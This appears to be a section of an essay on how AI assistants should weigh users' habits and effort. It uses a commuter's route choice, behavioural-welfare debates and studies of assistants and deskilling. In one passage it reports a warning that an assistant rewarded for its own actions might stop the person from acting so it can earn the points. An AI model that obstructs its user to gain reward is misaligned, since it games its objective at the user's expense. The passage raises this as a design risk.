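Levitt judged his volunteers' decisions partly by how happy they said they were months later, and an assistant could do the same after the commuter has spent a month on B. Bernheim doubts that such reports can replace choices as the standard. In his example, Norma says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but she chooses soda because she has to drive home, so her answer about happiness left out something that matters to her. A broader question about "satisfaction" may cover everything she cares about but weight it wrongly. If her parents used that word when she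 finished difficult tasks, it may make her think mainly of willpower. Similarly, a question about stress would favour the calmer road and leave out the extra ten minutes at home.

Even if people report how they feel at each moment, someone still has to decide how to weigh a bad first week against better months later.

Another difficulty is that after a month, B may be the commuter's new habit, and she may approve of it for the same reason she once approved of A. Bernheim objects that relying on regret arbitrarily favours the later point of view over the earlier one. An assistant with many users could compare people who moved from A to B with people who moved from B to A. If both groups prefer their new road, their reports probably reflect familiarity, but if both prefer B, it probably is the better road. Bernheim would use reports of well-being mainly to predict what people would choose when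 nobody can observe a well-informed choice.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that filtering out people's errors to find their real preferences assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences. On this model, a psychological shell of faulty attention, memory and self-control keeps the agent from acting on those preferences. Psychologists can explain the faults, but not how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. Dividing the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2 does not explain this either. System 2 evolved later, as an addition to System 1, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to make coherent decisions alone.

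Their main example is an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but this knowledge may not settle how he should weigh health against pleasure. If his reasons leave the choice open, he can take the more prominent item, as Joe does, without making an error. Removing Joe's limitations would then reveal no hidden preference.

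The same could be true of the commuter if B is faster and A is prettier. Perfect reasoning might not produce a ranking of the two, in which case her habit would have no true ranking to distort and φ would have no correct value. The objection is much weaker if she cares only about arriving sooner. Infante and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to call it a mistake when people pay more than they need to for identical energy, because the ranking by price doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions.

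Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's method can do without an inner agent. On her account, the analyst should respect people's desires about the features of their options, such as taste, health and cost. People combine these desires into an overall preference only when they have to choose, and they can misjudge which option serves them best. If the desires are too imprecise to rank the options, the analyst leaves them unranked. Thoma also wants strong evidence before anyone calls a choice a mistake. She admits that the method still overrides people's judgement about how to satisfy their desires, which some opponents of paternalism may not accept.

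In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden answers that people's sense of what matters may depend on context as much as their choices do. He accepts that an analyst can correct some simple errors, as when Norma picks a box because she has forgotten what is in it. But he objects to an experiment in which Bernheim and two co-authors asked people to value the same investment twice, once from its final payout and once from its rate of return. If someone misunderstood compound interest, the researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct. He replies that the two figures describe the same cash flow and neither is the right way to see it.

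The two sides agree on much of the commuter's case. Both could correct her if she had forgotten about a new bypass, and neither would overrule her if she preferred the view from A. They would probably disagree if she knew that B saves ten minutes but had never worked out that this comes to 38 hours a year. Bernheim's method would favour the choice she makes after seeing the total, while Sugden could ask why the total is a truer description than the ten minutes.

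Sugden instead judges policies by the opportunities they give people. A 30-year-old can see that a larger pension is to her advantage without knowing what she will want to spend it on at 70. An assistant could likewise make B easier to take while leaving A available. But when a self-driving car has to take one of two roads, this standard doesn't determine which.

Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for filtering. A doctor whose unconscious patient once gave conflicting answers about treatment may need a consistent set of preferences, and can construct one without claiming that the patient had it all along. Similarly, an assistant could present its value of φ to the commuter as a working assumption that she can change.

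### Habits valued for themselves

Many people regard some of their habits, such as an evening walk, a weekly ritual or a slow way of cooking, as part of who they are. An assistant has to decide whether the value of such a habit belongs in the reward, the penalty or neither.

Economists use the word *frame* for a feature of a decision that affects what people choose but not what is good for them. If a man walks every evening only because he always has, his history is a frame and belongs in the default, but if the walk itself matters to him, it belongs in the reward. The simplest way to find out is to ask him. Bernheim considers it less problematic to ask whether people care about something than to ask how much. An interruption can also provide evidence, since if the man goes back to walking as soon as a broken ankle heals, he probably values the walk.

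Misclassifying the walk can harm him. Suppose he walks on nine evenings in ten and otherwise watches television, with λ = 1. Like the commuter's lean toward A, his choices fit either a pure habit or a walk worth 2.2 units more to him than television. An assistant that assumes a habit will expect the loss from giving up the walk to fade. At the 5% rate assumed for the commuter, the total penalty is again about 26.5 units, even with φ = 1. If the walk is really worth 2.2 units more, his loss passes that figure on the thirteenth evening and keeps growing. With φ = 0, the assistant would expect no loss.

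The opposite error, which counts a mere habit as part of the reward, would keep the commuter on A indefinitely.

Some habits fit neither place, because their value depends on who carries them out. Someone who bakes every Sunday may care more about having made the bread than about having it, so an assistant that orders her an identical loaf would not give her what she values. The assistant could treat homemade and delivered bread as different outcomes with different rewards, but her past choices may not reveal those rewards. Bernheim describes a similar problem with Norman, a dieter who dislikes having to turn down tempting dishes. If his town has only one restaurant, his orders show what he prefers from each day's menu but not which menu he would rather face. If the baker has never had the chance to have bread delivered, the assistant has to ask her or offer a trial.

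For practical work, Bernheim recommends assuming that people don't care about the experience of choosing, except as it affects what they get. Without this assumption, a planner who chooses for them can't learn from their past choices, because they made those choices themselves. The assumption is reasonable for a pension form, but if someone values deciding for herself how to keep a ritual, it leaves out what an assistant should protect.

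Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences are the right target for AI systems. They argue that preferences fail to capture much of the content of people's values, and that a single utility scale ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure. They propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. One such norm might be to ask before replacing a routine, which would protect the baker's Sundays without assigning them a numerical value. But somebody would still have to decide which routines the norm covers, because an assistant that asked about every turn on the way to work would use up the attention it was supposed to save.

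## What an assistant should maximise when it cannot tell

Designers of AI assistants already have to decide whether to count the user's effort. Some reward the assistant only for completing the task, while others also subtract a penalty for the effort the user has to make.

### An assistant rewarded only for progress

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. They treated the problem as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at first. Here the function rewards progress toward a particular house, and only the person can see a transparent blueprint of it. The assistant has to infer the right house, out of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, from what the person builds.

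Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1 point. The points are the same whether the person or the assistant acts, and the reward function subtracts nothing for the person's effort.

Habit comes in only through the model of the person that the assistant trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and trained a network to imitate them. It predicted their actions well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. They therefore used piKL, which searches for better moves while staying close to the imitated ones, and tried three strengths for the pull toward imitation:

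| Pull toward imitation | Prediction error (lower is better) | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 60% | 82% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 36% | 65% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

They chose 30, which predicted almost as well as 50 and came much closer to the pace of real people. They made this choice without considering what people lose by building in an unfamiliar way. Leaving habit out entirely worked badly. Models that maximised only reward had built about 96% of the house after five minutes, and the assistants trained with them performed worst.

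Training the assistant was also difficult. With a standard reinforcement learning method, it learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by using one network to predict both the finished house and the person's next move, and a search algorithm to choose the assistant's actions from those predictions.

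Working alone, the simulated person took an average of 245 actions to build 90% of the house. With the new assistant, the person took 179 actions and 93% of the house was built, about a quarter of it by the assistant. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced the number of actions only to 241. Sixteen real people then built a house under each condition. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed fewer actions with the new assistant than alone.

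The habit term thus helps predict the person's actions but is absent from the assistant's objective, which amounts to setting φ to 0. This is easy to defend here because the assistant saves people work by doing it for them, though the saving is a by-product of faster progress. The assistant would score the same if the person worked twice as hard and the house went up at the same speed, and it would lose no points by taking over the part that someone enjoys building.

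### Assistants that count the user's effort

Zhu and colleagues built an assistant for forgetful people in a maze. It incurs a small penalty for giving a reminder and a larger one for telling the person which way to go. The designers chose these fixed penalties to cover both the user's mental load and the computing needed to produce the help, which makes them hard to interpret as a loss to the user. For instance, following a direction probably takes less thought than using a reminder, but giving a direction has the larger penalty.

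Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a language model to predict how a user would reply to a draft and to revise the draft before showing it. Its reward is

task score − 0.01 × effort

where effort is a weighted average of the number of turns (weight 0.5), the length of the assistant's messages (0.4) and the length of the user's messages (0.1). Each part is a fraction of a maximum, so effort runs from 0 to 1. The weights are the same for mathematics, coding and writing, and Zeng and colleagues do not derive them from anything users said or did. Even the longest possible conversation therefore costs only as much as one percentage point of task score.

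Saving effort can add at most one point to the reward, but the effort term seems to have a larger effect than that. When Zeng and colleagues removed the term from training, the score rose from 79.6% to 82.2% in mathematics and from 51.1% to 54.4% in coding, while the assistant's visible messages became 15 to 61% longer across the three domains. In mathematics and coding, then, the assistant trained without the term did better even when effort is counted. The differences in score are not much larger than their standard errors and may be partly chance.

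The training method could also be responsible. It compares four conversations about the same task and measures how far each one's reward is from the group's average, relative to the spread of the group's rewards. If all four get the same task score, small differences in effort account for the whole training signal. A designer who carefully estimated φ and used it as a weight in this kind of training might not get the trade-off they intended.

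Both assistants were tested with simulated users, so nobody could ask the users about their effort. The assistants' effort terms also differ from the KL penalty, because they penalise the interruptions and reading that the assistant imposes rather than departures from the user's habits. An assistant could reasonably include such a term even if φ were 0.

### Four rules for the commuter

Return to the commuter, who by habit takes the better road, B, on 10% of trips and whose own choices put her on it 45% of the time. Suppose an assistant can decide what share of her trips go by B, and she bears whatever part of the penalty is real. It knows her reward, her default and that λ is 1, but knows only that φ is somewhere between 0 and 1. It could follow any of four rules:

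- **Maximise reward alone.** It always sends her by B.
- **Maximise the full regularised objective.** It leaves her at 45%.
- **Use the expected φ.** Her welfare is a straight line in φ, so only the average matters. If every value is equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the best share is 86%.
- **Minimise the largest regret.** Regret here is the welfare she loses because the assistant does not know φ. *Minimax regret* chooses the share whose worst case is smallest.

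To work out the last rule, let x be the share of trips by B and KL(x) the divergence of that share from her default.

1. If the assistant knew φ, the best welfare it could achieve would be V(φ) = φ · ln( 0.9 + 0.1 · exp(2/φ) ). This is 0.494 when φ is 1, and it approaches 2 as φ approaches 0.
2. The regret from choosing x is V(φ) − 2x + φ · KL(x).
3. Each policy's welfare is a straight line in φ, and V follows the highest of these lines at every point, so it curves upward. Subtracting one straight line leaves a curve of the same kind, so for any x the regret is greatest at one end of the range, where φ is either 0 or 1.
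4. At φ = 0 the regret is 2 − 2x, which falls as x rises. At φ = 1 it is 0.494 − 2x + KL(x), which rises once x is above 45%. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal.
5. Setting them equal cancels the 2x and leaves KL(x) = 1.506. The solution is x = 0.839, and the regret is 2 − 2 × 0.839, or 0.32.

| Rule | Trips by B | Welfare if φ = 0 | Welfare if φ = 1 | Largest regret |
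|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 100% | 2.00 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
| Expected φ of 0.5 | 86% | 1.72 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Minimax regret | 84% | 1.68 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Full regularised objective | 45% | 0.90 | 0.49 | 1.10 |

Keeping the whole penalty has the largest worst-case regret, even though it looks like the cautious choice. The two middle rules do much better in the worst case, because raising the share of trips by B from 84% to 100% adds 0.80 nats of divergence for only 0.32 units of reward.

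The middle rules agree here partly by chance. If B were better by only 1 unit, minimax regret would send the commuter by B on 63% of trips and the expected-φ rule on 45%. If B were better by 3 units, the shares would be 94% and 98%. Minimax regret also depends heavily on the range of φ. Goldin and Reck allow that φ can exceed 1, and if it could be as high as 1.5, the share of trips by B under minimax regret would fall from 84% to 72% and the largest regret would rise to 0.57. An assistant with real evidence about φ should therefore use the expected-φ rule, and use minimax regret only when it can defend a range for φ but no probabilities within it.

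All these figures are based on a fixed default. If her habit adapts as quickly as in the earlier example, always taking B is better in the long run even at φ = 1, and the choice of rule matters mainly over the first few weeks.

### Caution about welfare

Naik and Reck have the planner maximise expected welfare, as in the third rule, if the planner can assign a probability to each view of a person's welfare. If several sets of probabilities seem plausible, they propose a more cautious rule, *max-min*, in which the planner judges each policy by the plausible set that gives it the lowest expected welfare. They describe this as playing against an "evil agent" who picks the probabilities after seeing the policy.

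In their example of default options, the evil agent always gives as much weight as possible to the view that the cost of opting out is real. The same happens with the commuter, because KL divergence is never negative. A higher φ can therefore only lower her welfare, and the worst case for every policy is φ = 1. If φ = 1 is plausible, max-min keeps the whole penalty and leaves her at 45%.

This result depends on how the planner compares welfare across views. Naik and Reck assume that someone who stays with the default is equally well off on either view. Without some such assumption, it makes no sense to ask on which view a person is worse off. Regret requires a weaker assumption because it compares each policy with the best one for the same φ, so adding a constant to the person's welfare under one view would not change it. A planner who uses max-min also ignores how much the person could have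 gained. Such a planner would leave the commuter on her habitual road to save her at most 0.80 units a trip, at the risk of forgoing a gain of 1.10.

A milder form of caution assigns probabilities to the views and penalises a policy when they disagree about its welfare. Suppose φ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The standard deviation of the commuter's welfare is then half her KL divergence. This standard deviation is 1.15 units if she always takes B, 0.79 if she takes it 86% of the time and 0.20 if she takes it 45% of the time. A planner who dislikes this uncertainty would choose a share somewhat below 86%, but not necessarily as low as 45%.

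The right rule is open to dispute, so designers should not build one value of φ permanently into the assistant's training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a similar result for prediction systems. Under certain conditions, training a system to predict accurately and applying preferences afterwards is at least as good as building the preferences into training, whatever decision the predictions later serve. Building them in can permanently blur distinctions that one user doesn't need but another does. By analogy, an assistant should estimate the commuter's reward, default and λ separately and treat φ as a setting. If it had learned only to recommend B on 84% of trips, a designer who later found that φ was 0.2 would have to retrain it.

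Gans also describes an exception. If people find it tiring to apply their own preferences to detailed predictions, a system with those preferences built in can serve them better. The commuter will not want to see estimates of λ every morning, so the assistant should apply φ for her and let her change it.

### Who does the work and who lives with the change

The four rules treat φ as a single number, but the commuter bears only the costs that the assistant leaves her with. Suppose the whole penalty is a real cost when she acts alone, and that 60% of it comes from planning, 30% from driving an unfamiliar road and 10% from disliking the change. The split is invented, but it shows how much the form of help matters:

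| What the assistant does | Share of the cost she still bears | Trips by B | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 100% | 45% | 0.49 |
| Plans the route, and she drives | 40% | 94% | 1.10 |
| Plans and drives | 10% | 100% | 1.77 |
| Removes A from her map and does nothing else | 100% | 100% | −0.30 |

In the first three rows, the share of trips by B is the best given the remaining costs. In the last row, the assistant forces her onto B without helping her adjust. The same evidence about what a habit is worth therefore supports dropping most of the penalty when the assistant does the work for her, but keeping all of it when the assistant only rearranges her surroundings.

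An assistant that changes someone's surroundings can easily overlook the disruption to their habits. Suppose it reorganises the folders on a woman's computer. She has no habits about what the assistant does, so a penalty on the assistant's own actions would miss the disruption. Later, she looks for a document in its old place. If it is now in a folder she used to try one time in a hundred, going straight there departs from her habit by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. To count this, the assistant has to predict what she will do after the change and compare that with her default.

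Rewarding an assistant for replacing human effort is also risky. Laidlaw and colleagues tried giving their assistant points only for its own actions, to make the training signal clearer. They warn that such an assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could earn the points itself. Penalising the user's effort has a similar weakness, because a user who is locked out of a task makes no effort. In either case, the reward for the finished task must be large and accurate enough to make obstruction a bad strategy.

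### Asking, trying and undoing

The assistant can also try to learn φ. In an assistance game, its reward depends on what the person wants, so it gains from finding out. The Minecraft assistant learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. But the house was the only unknown in its reward, so it had no reason to learn about anything else. An assistant will have a reason to find out whether leaving a habit hurts only if φ is one of the unknowns in its objective.

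The assistant has to ask the commuter about φ because her trips give no information about it. If φ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, her average welfare is at most 0.92 if the assistant doesn't ask, but would be 1.25 if it knew φ. At five minutes per unit of reward, the difference is equivalent to more than a minute and a half on every trip, so the benefit of one accurate answer would soon exceed the time spent on the question.

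Even a rough answer would help. If she could say only whether more or less than half of her reluctance reflects a real loss, the minimax-regret policies would be:

| What the assistant knows | Trips by B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| φ is between 0 and 1 | 84% | 0.32 |
| φ is between 0 and 0.5 | 98% | 0.04 |
| φ is between 0.5 and 1 | 64% | 0.07 |

An assistant can also ask too many questions. Zeng and colleagues found that encouraging their model to choose a wider mix of actions made it ask more questions and lowered its score in all three domains. The score fell most, by 7 points, in mathematics, where the problem already contained everything the model needed. Questions are most useful when only the user has the answer, as with φ. But even the commuter may not know how she would feel about a road she seldom drives.

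A trial would let her find out. If the assistant sent her by B for ten trips, she would gain 11 units compared with being left alone if φ is 0, and lose 8 if φ is 1 and her default does not adapt. If the two cases are equally likely, she gains slightly on average, even before counting anything the assistant learns. The 8-unit loss, equivalent to 40 minutes, would happen only once, while discovering that φ is 0 would gain her 1.10 units on every later trip.

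The assistant should ask her how the trips felt, early in the trial and again at the end, rather than watch which road she takes afterwards. If her default has not changed, the model predicts that she will go back to taking B on 45% of trips whatever the value of φ, so her return to A would not show that she disliked B.

A trial limits the loss only if she can undo it. A car can offer route A again at any time, but an assistant that persuaded her to move house to be near route B could not easily reverse the mistake. The assistant should require stronger evidence that φ is low before encouraging changes that are hard to undo.

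Naik and Reck's work on defaults also supports giving people options they can leave. Even if a planner's best guess is that everyone should have to choose for themselves, enough doubt about that guess makes it better to preselect the option that is best on average and let people opt out. However, setting the car to route B spares the commuter the trouble of choosing it without giving her the habit of taking it, so B still feels unfamiliar until she gets used to it.

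### Effort that maintains a skill

Effort that is unpleasant now can still be useful later because it maintains a skill. If an assistant takes over the effort, the person may be less able to manage when the assistant fails or is unavailable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines this loss, called *deskilling*, by comparing the decisions people make after an algorithm's help ends with those they would have made if they had never had it. It describes the evidence for deskilling as "nascent".

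The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), after hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without AI, down from 28.4% before. But the study was observational and covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, although one would expect them to fall if the doctors had lost skill.

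Experiments suggest that how people use an AI assistant matters more for learning than whether they have one. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 adults practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without help. People who practised with an AI assistant answered 62% of the test questions correctly, compared with 65% for people who practised without one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable loss. Only 39% of the people with the assistant ever asked it for a complete answer. Among everyone with access to AI, asking for complete answers on an extra tenth of the practice problems was associated with 32% lower odds of getting a test question right. This may be because weaker participants asked more often, although the analysis adjusted for how confident people were.

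In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who requested AI help did worse once the help was removed, and that how much they kept reasoning on their own mattered more than how often they asked. *Brainrot* (2026) describes Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 novice programmers. Those with AI help understood code less well and were worse at debugging, especially if they used the help passively.

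The KL penalty is a poor safeguard against this loss of skill. It discourages departures from habit, which learning a new skill requires. It also would not penalise an assistant for carrying out a person's usual routine for them, even though the person would then get no practice. An assistant should count lost skill separately, as the chance that the person will need the skill multiplied by what they would lose without it.

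For the commuter, this loss is probably small. Suppose a self-driving car fails on one trip in 50, and she then arrives 20 minutes late because she no longer knows the roads. Twenty minutes is 4 units, so she loses an average of 0.08 per trip, far less than the 1.28 she gains when the assistant plans and drives.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) analyses a similar trade-off for employers, who lose output now by keeping a less productive worker involved but preserve a skill they will need if the AI fails. The commuter could keep in practice by planning and driving one trip in ten herself. If φ is 1, she would lose an average of about 0.13 units per trip by doing this, which is more than the 0.08 it could save. If a failure would make her an hour late, the expected loss would be 0.24 and the practice would be worthwhile, provided that one trip in ten is enough to keep the skill.

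When practice is worth the effort, showing people how much they rely on an assistant may work better than rewarding them for using it less. After each problem, Maier and colleagues told some participants how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their practice. This feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer, and they did somewhat better on the test. Awarding more points for using less help made people use the assistant less often but had no clear effect on their test scores.
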